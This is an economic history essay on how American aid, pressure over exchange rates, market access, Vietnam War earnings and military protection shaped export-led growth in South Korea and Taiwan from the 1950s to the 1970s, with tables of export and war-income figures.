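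The records leave little doubt that American pressure brought about this devaluation. Korean newspapers, businessmen and legislators denounced it, and Park's government had been ruling it out for months. But the Koreans then went well beyond what the Americans had demanded. Within a week Park put Chang Ki-young, a newspaper executive and former central banker known as "the Bulldozer", in charge of economic policy. Chang recruited Kim Chung-yum, an economist who had argued that Korea must industrialise through exports, as Japan had. Much of Kim's programme came from an October 1963 report by the International Monetary Fund (IMF), whose recommendations earlier ministers had been too afraid of businessmen and the press to carry out.

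The new team gave exporters cheap credit and let them import materials free of duty. The share of permitted import items that received automatic approval rose from zero in June 1964 to almost 63 percent by December 1965. In March 1965 the government let the market set the exchange rate, then steadied it at about 270 won to the dollar, and the black-market premium disappeared.

The United States had wanted Korea to export more, though its advisers had not imagined an economy led by exports. Park had his own motive for exporting. Berger and Killen had just used food and dollars to force him into an election and a devaluation. Irwin argues that Park wanted his government never to be in that position again, which meant earning enough dollars to do without American aid.

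### Did the 1964 reforms start the boom?

Irwin's figures for South Korean exports make the turning point hard to place.

| Year | Official won per dollar, end of year | Exports (US$ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 1959 | 50 | 19.8 |
| 1961 | 130 | 40.9 |
| 1963 | 130 | 87 |
| 1965 | about 270 | 175 |

Exports roughly doubled in each two-year period. They grew as fast before the reforms of 1964–65 as during them, and Yoo concludes that their early growth led the government to promote them, rather than the reverse. In February 1964, three months before the devaluation, the government revised its plan to stress manufactured exports, responding to a boom already under way. If so, the American pressure that mattered most may have been the change in the exchange rate in January 1960 and the Dillon letter that October.

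The 1964 devaluation was still important. Exports grew in 1962 and 1963 even though the won was becoming overvalued, because the government subsidized exporters and gave them rights to import scarce goods, which they could sell at a large profit. This support would have had to grow as prices rose. An American calculation in January 1964 put the rate Korea needed just to offset inflation since 1961 at 240 won. So the new rate of 255 did little more than restore the position exporters had after the Dillon reforms, but without it they would probably have lost ground.

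Alice Amsden argued in a well-known 1989 book that the Korean state created exports with subsidies and coercion, and that the liberalising reforms of the mid-1960s had little importance. If that is right, American pressure over the exchange rate explains little. Larry Westphal, an economist himself sympathetic to industrial policy, replied that nothing he knew of the Korean economy supported this reading, and ranked the exchange rate as the most important incentive to export. The export collapse of the 1950s is also hard to explain if the exchange rate did not matter. Still, opening up to trade was only part of the later growth. Irwin cites an estimate by Connolly and Yi that trade reforms between 1962 and 1989 account for 17 percent of Korea's catch-up with the leading industrial countries in output per factory worker.

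American pressure also has to be weighed against the American aid that came before it. For most of the 1950s, American aid paid for the policy that American advisers were asking Rhee to abandon. If the United States had given less aid, the Koreans might have had to devalue earlier, though the people who depended on aid for food would have suffered.

### Taiwan's economists

Taiwan had the same problem in a milder form. The government fixed the New Taiwan dollar (NT$) against the US dollar while prices kept rising, and rationed foreign currency. At the end of 1953 officials were receiving 3,729 applications for import licences a week and could grant only 7 percent of the dollars firms asked for. Firms with licences could sell imported wheat flour for 48 percent more than it had cost them, and woollen clothes for 350 percent more, according to Irwin's study of Taiwan.

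Most officials opposed devaluation. They expected it to raise prices and doubted it would raise exports, since international agreements largely fixed how much sugar and rice Taiwan could sell. One of them, the electrical engineer K. Y. Yin, changed his mind after meeting S. C. Tsiang, a Chinese economist at the IMF, in 1952. Tsiang gave Yin a short book by the British economist James Meade on combining planning with markets, reportedly the first economics book Yin had read. Two years later Yin, by then minister of economic affairs, invited Tsiang and another IMF economist, T. C. Liu, to spend the summer studying Taiwan's economy.

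In two memoranda, dated September and November 1954, Tsiang and Liu proposed replacing the various exchange rates, licences and subsidies with a single realistic rate. Exporters would hand their dollars to the government at the official rate and receive certificates, which they could sell to importers at the market price. Exporters would thus earn the full value of their dollars, and importers could get dollars without asking an official. The certificates could be used only to buy imports, so nobody could use them to send money abroad, which was one of the government's main fears.

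They also answered the argument about inflation. Suppose an importer buys $1 of goods for NT$25 at the official rate and, because such goods are scarce, sells them for NT$36. If the government devalues to NT$36 and lets anyone import, the goods cost the importer NT$36. He loses his windfall, but shoppers pay roughly what they paid before. Devaluation has this effect only if the government relaxes its import controls at the same time.

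For more than three years, very little came of this. P. Y. Hsu, the finance minister, controlled foreign exchange and defended the existing system. Yin resigned in July 1955 after being accused of corruption and returned to government only in August 1957, after he was exonerated. By then Congress had begun to cut aid. Chiang Kai-shek set up a committee on the shortage of foreign currency, and it split between Yin, who wanted to follow Tsiang and Liu, and Hsu, who doubted that the Americans would reduce their support by much.

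In February 1958 C. K. Yen, who headed Taiwan's council for American aid, returned from the United States and reported that aid would indeed fall and that American officials favoured reform. Yen sided with Yin and won over the vice president, Chen Cheng, who persuaded Chiang. Hsu resigned in March. On 12 April the government replaced five exchange rates with two and introduced the certificates. It devalued the currency from NT$25 to NT$36 in November 1958 and to NT$40 in 1960, when it also moved to a single rate.

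Exports rose by 50 percent in 1959. Cotton textile exports grew from $2 million in 1957 to $29 million in 1962. Inflation did not speed up, as Hsu had feared it would. Yin's fellow reformer K. T. Li later wrote that nobody had any inkling of the growth to come.

### Ideas, persuasion or the end of the money

Irwin credits the economists. Taiwan had no change of leadership and no sudden crisis, exporters had little influence, and no foreign lender had set conditions. The memoranda survive in the archives of the Academia Sinica, Taiwan's national academy, and their recommendations closely match what Yin did in 1958. In a 1959 article, Yin defended the reforms with much the same arguments as Tsiang and Liu.

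Stephan Haggard and Chien-kuo Pang, in a 1994 study that Irwin quotes, put more weight on the shortage of dollars. They argue that officials reformed the exchange rate because they were worried about foreign currency, in both the short and the long run, and about the corruption that had grown up around the licences. Declining aid would have made the worry about currency more urgent. Li's recollections support their argument, since he said that one practical reason for the reforms was to rely less on American aid. The timing supports it too. The memoranda had been available since 1954, and the committee was deadlocked even after Yin's return, but it reached a decision within weeks of Yen's news from Washington, which settled the point Hsu had been relying on.

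But a government short of dollars can restrict imports instead of promoting exports. Taiwan had been short of dollars for most of the decade and had rationed them. When Park faced falling aid and shrinking reserves in 1963, he tightened import controls. Falling aid seems to explain why Taiwan acted in 1958, while the advice of Tsiang and Liu explains why it devalued instead of adding more controls.

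James Lee (2020), in *American Diplomacy and Export-Oriented Industrialization on Taiwan*, gives the Americans a larger part than Irwin does. Chiang and the generals around him cared about recovering the mainland, and the ruling party had traditionally favoured state socialism. James Lee argues that American officials changed how these leaders saw the place of economic development in their *grand strategy*, the overall plan by which a state uses its resources to pursue its aims, and that this won the reformers support at the top. On his account, the Americans had to use persuasion because Taiwan was too important to them to make a believable threat to cut it off.

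James Lee draws on the papers of Chiang and Yen, the letters and diaries of Chen Cheng, and State Department files. These sources bear on a gap in the story. Irwin quotes the scholar Yongping Wu, who thinks that Chiang's support was pivotal but that how Chen obtained it "remains a mystery". If Chen used American arguments about strategy, the economists' memoranda alone would not have been enough to win Chiang's support.

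The later history of aid also fits persuasion better than a threat. A patron that makes aid conditional promises, in effect, to keep paying if the client complies. Taiwan reformed, but the Americans still ended their economic programme in June 1965. Congress had made the cuts of 1957, and Taiwan could not have avoided them by devaluing. The Americans did offer one clear bargain, in December 1959, when they proposed an extra $20 million to $30 million in return for further reforms. Yin answered within two weeks with a 19-point plan to encourage investment, but the government had already devalued more than a year before the offer.

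The United States therefore influenced both countries, but by different means. In South Korea, American officials withheld specific sums until the government took specific steps. In Taiwan, they announced that the money was running out and argued for using the rest better. Irwin is right that Washington played little direct part in the Taiwanese reform of 1958, but Yen's trip makes it hard to call that reform purely Taiwanese.

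### When a patron's threat is credible

A threat to withhold aid works only if the client believes that the patron would carry it out. A patron has to weigh what it might gain against the danger that the client collapses. Ignoring the money it saves, it should carry out the threat only if:

*p* × *R* > *q* × *L*

Here *p* is the chance that withholding aid brings about the reform, *R* is the reform's value to the patron, *q* is the chance that withholding aid brings down the client, and *L* is the patron's loss if it does.

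For a frontline state, *L* is enormous. Suppose the patron considers the client's fall 20 times as bad as the reform is good, and the client has an even chance of giving in. The threat is then worth carrying out only if the risk of collapse is below 2.5 percent. If the client can work this out, it can refuse the reform and expect the aid to continue. A weak client may have more bargaining power than a strong one, because a small cut in aid could destroy it.

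American officials in Seoul knew this. In 1963, with food short and an election coming, the embassy urged an immediate announcement of more food aid. In its *Telegram From the Embassy in Korea to the Department of State*, it warned that holding the aid back to get firm guarantees would "only add to country's frustrations and worsen matters". Killen used the same shortage to extract concessions. The shortage made the government more likely to give in but also more likely to fall, so Americans who agreed about the facts could disagree about what to do.

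The threats that worked tended to be small. A patron that withholds $15 million or delays a shipment of wheat puts pressure on a government without abandoning the country, and it can resume the aid as soon as the government responds. The 1961 task force recommended instalments for this reason, and kept them separate from the aid that supported Korea's defence. Rhee would have found it far harder to believe a threat to cut the whole programme drastically, as Cronk proposed.

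Sometimes the Americans did not need Rhee's consent. In 1954 they paid their Korean employees in dollars, and in 1960 they changed the rate at which they repaid expenses. Both steps took away Rhee's means of resisting them.

Congress also made American threats to cut aid more credible. An ambassador might be bluffing, but he might not be able to restore money that Congress had refused to vote. By late 1963 Park's reserves covered about three months of imports, so he had little time to wait and see whether the Americans would relent.

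Rhee had been in a better position. In November 1954, when his government seemed to be weakening, embassy officials could see no obvious successor, so pushing him hard might have left the Americans with nobody to work with. They also needed local currency for their troops, and they believed Korea's army had to stay in the field whatever the government did about the exchange rate.

Clients can also break their promises, as Park's government did in 1963. The patron must then find out and threaten again. A threat to withhold aid over one issue loses force if the client expects the aid for other reasons. In May 1964 Berger doubted that a new aid package would lead Korea to settle with Japan, because the Koreans already had assurances of aid with or without a settlement, according to a note to the U.S. State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in Korea* of that month.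 The two countries did settle in June 1965.

American leverage over South Korea shrank as exports grew. Killen's successor, Joel Bernstein, offered extra money for reforms he liked instead of withholding aid, and relations became much friendlier. But when Ronald McKinnon, an American economist working for the aid agency, proposed a uniform tariff of 20 percent for most goods, protected industries objected and the government cut tariffs only slightly. By 1967 Korea could borrow abroad and needed American aid and advice much less. In 1973 Park launched a drive to build heavy industry, including steel, which the Americans had refused to finance a decade earlier.

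## How much did the American market and American wars contribute?

A realistic exchange rate gave Korean and Taiwanese factories a reason to export, but they still needed foreign customers. In 1960 South Korea sent 63 percent of its exports to Japan and under 7 percent to the United States, as Frank, Kim and Westphal (1975) show in *Exports and the Growth and Structure of the Economy*. By 1968 the American share was 52 percent.

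### Where the exports went

Taiwan turned to the American market a few years later than South Korea. The table shows the share of each country's exports that went to the United States and Japan. The Taiwanese figures come from Schive's *Trade Patterns and Trends of Taiwan* (1987).

| Year | South Korea to US | South Korea to Japan | Taiwan to US | Taiwan to Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1961 | 9% | 50% | 22% | 29% |
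| 1965 | 35% | 25% | 22% | 30% |
| 1970 | 47% | 28% | 40% | 15% |

After 1970 the American share fell back. In 1980 it was 34 percent for Taiwan and about a quarter for South Korea, and in 1990 it was around 30 percent for both. But the dollar amounts kept growing. Taiwan's sales to the United States rose from $7.4 billion in 1980 to $21.7 billion in 1990, according to the CIA's *Newly Industrializing Economies* (1997).

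Exports were also growing faster than the economy, so dependence on American buyers could grow even as their share of exports fell. If exports made up half of Taiwan's trade, its sales to Americans rose from about a tenth of GDP in 1970 to about a sixth in 1980.

The United States' share of South Korea's exports fell from 47 to 32 percent in 1973. The yen had risen against the won, and Korean firms sold about three times as much to Japan as they had the year before. Their sales to the United States still grew by about a third. By then South Korean exporters could find other customers quickly, at least when exchange rates helped them.

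The goods that South Korea and Taiwan exported changed as much as their customers did. In 1961 primary products such as tungsten, coal, dried seaweed and fish made up 78 percent of South Korea's exports. In 1971, 86 percent were manufactured goods. Clothing, footwear, wigs and electrical goods, none of which the country had exported in 1961, accounted for 39 percent of exports in 1972. Wigs brought in $101 million in 1970, a tenth of all exports. Textiles rose from 14 percent of Taiwan's exports in 1960 to 32 percent in 1970, then fell to 23 percent in 1980 as electrical goods and electronics reached 18 percent.

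### What was special about American access

The United States mostly charged the same duties on these goods as on those from other countries. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the treaty that governed most world trade after 1947, members generally had to charge one another the lowest rate they charged anyone. The United States extended those rates to nearly all non-Communist countries, including Taiwan, which had left the agreement in 1950, and South Korea, which joined only in 1967. In 1976 it also dropped its duties on a long list of goods from more than 100 developing countries. Taiwan and South Korea were among the heaviest users of this scheme until the United States removed them in 1989.

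The United States restricted imports from South Korea and Taiwan in textiles, the most important industry for both countries. An international arrangement of 1962 let importing countries set quotas on cotton goods. Asian producers moved into synthetic fibres, which it did not cover. In 1971 the Nixon administration, under pressure from American mills, got Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Hong Kong to accept limits on synthetic and woollen textiles too. The Multi-Fibre Arrangement of 1974 extended such quotas to much of the world's textile trade.

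Quotas did less damage than one might expect. They capped the number of shirts but not their value, so a factory could earn more by making better ones. They also held back Japan and Hong Kong, which had been selling to Americans for longer, and later protected the Korean and Taiwanese share of the market against cheaper newcomers. Clothing still made up more than a fifth of South Korea's exports in 1971.

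The United States also tolerated trade protection in both countries. South Korea's average tariff was 40 percent in 1962 and stayed high until the 1970s, and its government subsidised exporters throughout. American officials did not press hard for access to these markets until the 1980s. But the United States also tolerated high tariffs in many other poor countries, including India, which was not an ally.

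The United States made a special effort to help South Korea find buyers. Park Keunho (2003), in *The Vietnam War and the 'Miracle of East Asia'*, uses American and Korean government records to trace this help to the war in Vietnam. When President Park visited Washington in May 1965, President Johnson promised to promote trade with Korea and relax the "Buy American" rules on war purchases for its benefit. In 1967 George Ball, a former under secretary of state, took representatives of 23 American companies and several banks to look for business in Korea. Ball reported that 17 of the companies were following up or planned to. Foreign direct investment in Korea totaled $11 million in all the years up to 1965 and $245 million between 1966 and 1972.

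This help probably sped up the boom but cannot have started it. The share of South Korea's exports going to the United States had already risen from 7 to 35 percent by 1965, and the first Korean combat troops left for Vietnam only in October of that year.

### Japanese money and Japanese materials

South Korea and Japan had no diplomatic relations until 1965, twenty years after Japanese rule ended. American officials wanted a settlement, which would also get Japan to help pay for South Korea's development. Park's government signed the treaty in June 1965 despite large student protests. Japan promised $300 million in grants, $200 million in government loans and about $300 million in commercial credit. The package was worth more than four years of South Korea's exports at the 1965 level. Some of the money later went into a steelworks at Pohang, the kind of project American officials had refused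 to finance.

Japan then became South Korea's second source of capital. By Park Keunho's count, $4.09 billion came in from abroad between 1966 and 1972, 48 percent of it from the United States and 27 percent from Japan.

Japanese firms also supplied the materials. A Korean factory making clothes for Americans typically bought cloth or yarn from Japan, and imports made up about 70 percent of the raw materials in Korean clothing exports. Across all Korean exports, directly imported inputs accounted for 37 to 46 percent of the value from 1967 to 1973. In 1971, Korea kept about $54 of every $100 in exports after paying for those inputs. Taiwan followed the same pattern. In 1970 it bought 41 percent of its imports from Japan but sold only 15 percent of its exports there.

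South Korea and Taiwan therefore depended on Japanese suppliers as well as American customers. They would have had much less to sell without Japanese materials and machines, which they would have had trouble paying for without their sales to Americans.

### How much growth came from freer trade?

Irwin cites an estimate that trade reforms explain 17 percent of South Korea's catch-up. It comes from *How Much of South Korea's Growth Miracle Can Be Explained by Trade Policy?* (2015), in which the economists Michelle Connolly and Kei-Mu Yi compare the country's factory workers with those of the G7, the seven largest industrial democracies.

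Connolly and Yi built a mathematical model of two economies, South Korea and the G7, and fitted it to data from the early 1960s. They then introduced three policy changes. South Korea let exporters import materials and machines duty-free, it gradually cut its general tariffs from 40 to 13 percent, and G7 tariffs on manufactures fell from 14 to 5 percent through American-backed GATT negotiations. Lower tariffs raise output in the model because each country specialises in what it does relatively well and because machines become cheaper.

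Most of the effect comes from goods that cross borders more than once. Suppose a shirt costs $3 to make in the United States, $2 for cloth and $1 for sewing. An American company could ship the cloth to Korea for sewing and bring the shirt back. At the 1962 tariff rates, Korea would charge 80 cents on the cloth and the United States would charge 14 percent on the finished shirt. Even if Korean workers sewed for nothing, the shirt would cost $3.19, so nobody would send the cloth. If Korea exempts the cloth from its tariff, the company saves money as long as the sewing costs less than 63 cents. If the American tariff then falls to 5 percent, that limit rises to 86 cents.

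In this example Korea had to act first, because its own tariff was enough to prevent the trade. The American cut then made the trade more profitable. The two policies reinforce each other, which is why Connolly and Yi's 2012 draft finds that all three changes together have almost twice the sum of their separate effects. Any division of the 17 percent between Seoul and Washington would be arbitrary.

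The 17 percent estimate is not very firm. A 2009 draft of the study put it at up to 32 percent and the 2012 draft at about 20 percent. All versions also leave out a great deal. Connolly and Yi hold technology constant, so Korean firms in the model learn nothing from their foreign customers. The model also assumes that the prospect of factory jobs does not lead anyone to stay in school longer. For these reasons they regard 17 percent as a lower bound, according to the American Economic Association's *Can trade policy drive economic development?* (2015).

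They also ask a narrower question than the one about patronage: how much lower tariffs added for a country that could already sell to the G7, which took 74 percent of South Korea's exports in 1962. If South Korea had lost that market altogether and found no other buyers, its catch-up would have shrunk by far more than 17 percent. The model also assumes balanced trade, so it leaves out American aid and foreign loans. It doesn't cover the devaluation of 1964 or cheap credit for exporters either.

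### What South Korea earned in Vietnam

In 1964 the United States began asking its allies to send forces to South Vietnam. South Korea sent a medical unit that September, engineers early in 1965 and about 18,000 combat troops in October. It soon had nearly 50,000 soldiers there, more than any foreign country except the United States. More than 300,000 served before the last left in 1973. Up to 100,000 Korean civilians also worked in Vietnam, according to Matheny's *The Forgotten Ally* (2021).

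The Americans paid for this. Their main promises are in the Brown Memorandum, a letter of 4 March 1966 from Winthrop Brown, the American ambassador, to South Korea's foreign minister. The U.S. State Department had approved a nearly final draft in January, when it wanted another division and brigade. In it the United States undertook to:

- equip the extra troops, pay all their costs and replace them with new units in Korea;
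- pay them allowances of up to thirty times what soldiers earned at home, and double the agreed compensation for deaths and wounds;
- buy supplies for Korean forces in Vietnam from Korea where practicable, and some supplies for American and South Vietnamese forces too, if Korean prices were competitive;
- let Korean firms compete for construction work in Vietnam;
- lend Korea more than the $150 million already agreed, and give more help with promoting exports.

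The Americans would draw up a list of goods that they would buy only from Korea, without asking other foreign producers for bids. That was a real privilege, but they did not commit to buying any particular amount. In the telegram that carried the draft, officials in Washington admitted that the US Army's purchasing agency was not yet buying much from Korea, but they expected the list to change this.

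Korean troops' pay was less generous than the draft suggested. The draft put their allowances at about four times the pay of South Vietnamese troops, but that same winter the American embassy in Seoul learned that some low-ranking Koreans might be getting less than their Vietnamese counterparts. Park Keunho gives allowances of $51.10 for a Korean private, $55.80 for a Vietnamese private and $235.20 for an American private.

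Soldiers and civilian workers sent home 36 percent of what South Korea earned from the war between 1965 and 1972. Construction, cargo handling and other military services brought in 28 percent. Exports of goods also came to about 28 percent, and insurance and other items made up the remaining 8 percent. (Park Keunho prints a total of $1.22 billion, but the breakdown implies $1.02 billion, which agrees with other counts.)

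A few Korean companies did very well during the Vietnam War. Hanjin, a small local haulier before the war, earned about $25 million a year moving American military cargo. Hyundai Construction made profits of 2.8 billion won between 1966 and 1972, about seven times its entire sales in 1965, and used the money to start making cars and ships. Korean builders took what they had learned in Vietnam to the Middle East, where they won orders worth $13.4 billion in 1982.

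### Why the estimates of war income differ

Historians' accounts of this income seem to contradict one another. Two widely used sets of figures appear in Baek (2013), a brief for the Asan Institute, a South Korean think tank, and in Frentzos (2019), in *Casualties of War*.

| Estimate | Period | Given by |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion in hard currency | 1965–72 | Asan Institute |
| 3.0–3.5% of GNP a year | 1967–69 | Park Keunho |
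| 7–8% of GDP a year | 1966–69 | Asan Institute, Frentzos |
| 19% of foreign earnings | 1966–69 | Frentzos |
| 40% of foreign exchange earnings | after two years of deployment | Asan Institute |
| $4.6–5 billion in all | whole deployment | Frentzos, Asan Institute |

The first two estimates are consistent. South Korea exported $335 million of goods in 1967, almost 9 percent of GNP, so war income of 3.5 percent of GNP was about $130 million. That is plausible for a peak year if the total over eight years was $1 billion.

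The same $130 million equals 39 percent of the year's goods exports, so the 40 percent figure probably compares war income with goods exports alone. The 19 percent figure covers more years and seems to use a broader total, which would include services and the dollars American forces spent in Korea.

The largest totals include things that South Korea could not spend. The Asan Institute's $5 billion includes the extra military aid that came with the deployment. American military aid rose from about $820 million in 1961–65 to $1.6 billion in 1966–70, an increase of nearly $160 million a year. Adding that to the cash earnings would raise them from 3.5 percent of GNP to between 7 and 8 percent. That may well explain the higher percentage, though the Asan Institute brief cites a newspaper article for it.

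The extra military aid had some economic value because it allowed the government to cut defence from 33 percent of its spending in 1964 to 22 percent in 1969 and to invest more. But a tank worth a million dollars does not give the economy a million dollars to invest, so the lower estimate is the better measure of income.

War income of 3 to 3.5 percent of GNP cannot directly explain the rise in growth from 5.5 percent a year in the early 1960s to 11.8 percent in the late 1960s. Its rapid increase from 0.6 percent of GNP in 1965 might have added one or two percentage points to growth in each of the next two years, but after 1967 its share of the economy was falling.

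Money from the war could have mattered more through investment, which rose from 14 percent of GNP in the early 1960s to 23 percent in the late 1960s. If South Koreans had invested every dollar of it, it would have paid for about a third of that increase. The true share must be smaller, because soldiers' families spent some of the money on food and rent. But the dollars were especially useful for buying foreign machines. Goods exports of $335 million in 1967 earned only about $200 million after the cost of imported materials, while earning soldiers' pay required almost no imports.

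The Vietnam War also increased South Korea's sales to the United States. Sales to Vietnam never exceeded about 6 percent of South Korea's exports, but Park Keunho cites a congressional report that the country sold $250 million of war supplies to the United States between 1966 and 1970. That was a fifth of its exports to the United States. Without those orders, the American share of its total exports over the five years would have been about 42 percent instead of 47, so most of the American demand came from ordinary customers.

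### The price, and how the government presented it

About 5,000 South Korean soldiers died in Vietnam. Park Keunho counts 5,051 killed and 10,411 injured, Frentzos gives slightly higher figures, and Matheny counts over 4,400 dead. A veterans' association says that 74,230 South Korean veterans suffer from illnesses caused by the defoliants that American aircraft sprayed, and that 10,000 had died of these illnesses by May 2001. The researcher Ku Su-jeong, who interviewed survivors, estimates that South Korean troops massacred 8,000 to 9,000 Vietnamese civilians.

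Dongwon Lee, who has studied how Park's government publicised the Brown Memorandum at home, finds that the government exaggerated what it had won for modernising the army. It also concealed the clauses on overseas pay and on compensation for the dead and wounded, because critics could have used them to call the soldiers mercenaries.

After his re-election in 1967, Park began to complain openly that the Americans were not keeping their promises. In a joint working group, the Americans said they had kept nearly all of them. South Korean officials disagreed until 1968–69, when they accepted the American view because the press and the opposition were asking what the country had received for its soldiers. Official South Korean claims from these years are therefore weak evidence of how much the war brought in, even where the American government agreed with them.

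### Taiwan's smaller part in the war

Chiang's government also offered troops, and in late 1964 the two governments were planning to send some. The Americans cancelled the plan because they feared it would give China a reason to intervene and worried about anti-Chinese feeling in Vietnam. Taiwan never had more than 31 people there, so it earned almost nothing from soldiers' pay and had no equivalent of the Brown Memorandum.

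Taiwan sold goods for the Vietnam War. In 1966 Japan's tariff association complained that South Korea and Taiwan were getting most of the orders Japan might have expected. But Park Keunho does not list Taiwan among the economies that gained most. In 1968 war purchases were worth 7.8 percent of GNP in Singapore, 4.7 percent in Thailand and 3.5 percent in South Korea.

Taiwan nevertheless grew slightly faster than South Korea. Between 1965 and 1981 its GDP rose by 9.4 percent a year and South Korea's by 8.6 percent, according to Scitovsky's *Economic Development in Taiwan and South Korea*. South Korea's exports grew faster, by 26 percent a year compared with 19 percent, but from a much lower starting point. The Vietnam War probably helped South Korea catch up after a late start, but it does not seem to have been necessary for a boom of this kind. Income from the war was also not enough to produce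 a boom on the same scale, since Thailand earned proportionally more from it and is still much poorer than South Korea.

### Would any poor country have grown with the same access?

In 1961 South Korea's income per head was 11 percent of the American level, about the same as Sri Lanka's. Sri Lanka, India and Pakistan had belonged to the GATT since 1948 and faced the same normal American tariffs. Yet their sales to the United States stagnated in the late 1960s, while East Asia's grew by about 20 percent a year between 1965 and 1972. Park Keunho thinks the Vietnam War explains part of the difference, and South Asia did miss out on war orders. But those orders made up only a fifth of South Korea's sales in the United States. South Asian governments also protected their home markets heavily, and few of their manufacturers had much reason to export.

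The Philippines had better access to the American market than South Korea or Taiwan. It was a former American colony, and until 1974 the United States charged its goods less than the normal duty. In Park Keunho's comparison, it is the only East Asian economy that did not grow faster after 1965 than in the first half of the 1960s. The lower duties could even discourage new industries, because they made traditional exports, such as sugar, more profitable.

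Hong Kong, by contrast, was a British colony with no equivalent of the Brown Memorandum, and its textile mills faced American quotas from the early 1960s. It still grew about as fast as Taiwan and South Korea by selling clothes and other light manufactures to many of the same customers. A poor economy could therefore succeed in the American market without being an American client, if its firms had a reason to export.

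But poor countries could not all have done this at once. In 1972 South Korea sold the United States about $780 million of goods, which was 1.4 percent of American imports and roughly $24 for each South Korean. If India, with about 560 million people, had sold as much per head, its sales would have come to more than $13 billion, or nearly a quarter of American imports that year. American textile mills had already won quotas against far smaller quantities.

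## Did American protection help, or the fear of losing it?

South Korea and Taiwan built their export industries within reach of hostile armies. American forces kept those armies away, and some economists think this protection did more for growth than aid did. Some political scientists argue instead that the two governments built strong economies because they felt so unsafe.

### What the United States promised

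The United States and South Korea signed a mutual defence treaty on 1 October 1953, two months after the ceasefire. It committed each country to act against an attack on the other in the Pacific, but left each to decide how under its own constitution. Oh notes in *The Two Koreas and the Vietnam War* that no clause made an American response automatic. The U.S. Senate (1954) approved the treaty with an added "understanding" that it covered only an external attack on territory Washington recognised as lawfully under South Korean control, so it would not oblige the United States to help if President Rhee attacked the North. According to the National Archives of Korea's *The Korea-U.S. Mutual Defense Treaty and Modernization of the Korean Military*, the treaty took effect on 17 November 1954, the day the two governments initialled their aid agreement.

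Taiwan got a similar treaty on 2 December 1954. It covered Taiwan and the Pescadores, a group of small islands in the strait, and let the United States station forces there. It did not automatically cover the islands Chiang's troops held just off the mainland coast. Chiang's government agreed not to attack the mainland without American consent. The treaty lapsed after Washington recognised Beijing in 1979.

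American troops made the promise to defend South Korea more believable, because a North Korean invasion would have killed Americans from the first day. South Korea hosted 3.34 million troop-years (one soldier stationed for one year) between 1950 and 2000, an average of about 65,000 soldiers, though the war years raise that average. Only Germany and Japan hosted more. Taiwan hosted far fewer and relied mainly on the Seventh Fleet.

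The United States also paid for much of its clients' own forces. Oh cites estimates that American military aid supplied 80 percent of South Korea's defence budget in the 1950s. Lee and Chang's figures for Taiwan imply that military aid averaged about 7 percent of GDP between 1950 and 1967.

### Survival, risk and the cost of an army

American protection almost certainly kept both states in existence, which could have helped them grow, but survival does not explain the timing of the boom. South Korea had a defence treaty with the United States and American troops on its soil from 1954, yet its economy grew slowly in the 1950s and about three times as fast in the late 1960s. Protection may have been necessary in both periods, but something else must have changed between them.

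Protection could also have encouraged investment by reducing the risk of losing everything. Suppose a factory earns 20 percent a year, and its owner sees a one-in-ten chance each year that an invasion will wipe it out. The expected return is 0.9 × 1.20 − 1, or 8 percent. If an American guarantee reduces that chance to one in a hundred, the expected return rises to nearly 19 percent.

Foreign investors, however, had put very little into South Korea by the end of 1965, more than a decade after the treaty took effect. Safety seems to have attracted little money until the country also had profitable things to invest in. After that, safety probably mattered a great deal. According to Oh, South Korea had obtained $2.7 billion in foreign loans with American help by 1971, and banks would hardly have lent so much to a country they expected to fall.

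The remaining possibility is that protection freed money that would otherwise have gone to defence. The saving depends on how large an army the client would have kept without help, so the figure of 80 percent can overstate it. Suppose an army costs 10 percent of national output and the patron pays four-fifths of the bill, leaving the client to spend 2 percent. If the client alone could have afforded only a smaller army costing 4 percent, the patron has saved it 2 percent of output, not 8.

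Both countries still spent heavily on defence. In the mid-1950s nearly half of South Korea's government spending went to defence and the police, and most of Taiwan's central budget went to the military. Their armies also kept many young men out of other work. About one in thirty South Koreans was a soldier in 1957, and the share in Taiwan was larger. American money seems mostly to have paid for larger armies, as Washington intended.

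South Korea freed some money for investment in the late 1960s, partly by fighting in Vietnam. The Johnson administration had been planning to cut military aid and American troop numbers in Korea, and Oh argues that Park sent soldiers to Vietnam to prevent the cuts. The United States suspended the planned aid cuts, and between 1965 and 1971 it supplied 170 aircraft, 25 ships and 630 combat vehicles.

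Rhee had offered troops in 1954 and Park in 1961, and Washington had declined both times. Even with a treaty, South Korea's leaders were evidently looking for ways to make the Americans stay.

### Did countries with American troops grow faster?

The broadest evidence that American protection helped comes from Jones and Kane (2011). *U.S. Troops and Foreign Economic Growth* compares Pentagon counts of American soldiers in each country from 1950 to 2000 with growth in GDP per head from 1960 to 2000. Comparable GDP figures were available for 94 countries.

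Their main equation is:

growth per year = 0.35 × log₁₀(troop-years) + the effects of other conditions

Troop-years are measured on a logarithmic scale, so each tenfold increase, whether from 1,000 to 10,000 or from 10,000 to 100,000, goes with about 0.35 percentage points of extra growth a year. The other conditions are income per head, primary schooling and life expectancy, all measured in 1960. Those three explain about 47 percent of the differences in growth between countries, and adding troops raises this to 54 percent.

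The result holds up in many checks. Without Germany, Japan and South Korea, the estimate falls only to 0.28. The link between troops and growth also remained statistically significant when Jones and Kane added 21 other variables one at a time, including the rule of law, openness to trade, wars and coups. When they followed countries from decade to decade, a tenfold rise in troops was followed by about half a percentage point of extra annual growth in the next decade. American economic and military aid, by contrast, did not help predict growth.

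Even if the whole relationship is causal, it explains only a modest part of South Korea's rise. Sri Lanka, which was about as poor as South Korea in 1961, hosted 463 American troop-years over the half-century, so the equation gives South Korea an advantage of about 1.3 points of growth a year. Over 40 years, that advantage would make South Korea about 70 percent richer than it would otherwise have been, but it actually became several times as rich as Sri Lanka.

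The Philippines is harder to explain. It hosted 673,000 troop-years, a fifth of South Korea's total. Because the equation uses a logarithmic scale, it predicts a difference in growth of only a quarter of a percentage point a year. Yet the Philippines was 35 percent richer per head than South Korea in 1960 and 70 percent poorer in 1990.

Jones and Kane's sample excludes Taiwan, and also South Vietnam, which had no comparable GDP figures. They regret leaving Vietnam out because it has since grown faster than its neighbours, but the state that American troops were defending there collapsed in 1975. Omitting this case, the worst failure of American protection, probably makes that protection look safer than it was.

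### Do troops cause growth?

Jones and Kane think it unlikely that American commanders stationed troops in countries that were going to grow anyway, and South Korea is their best example. The United States had withdrawn its forces before the invasion of June 1950, and in January of that year Secretary of State Dean Acheson had left Korea outside America's defense perimeter. Nobody sent troops there in expectation of an economic miracle. After the Second World War, many economists had higher hopes for Africa and Latin America.

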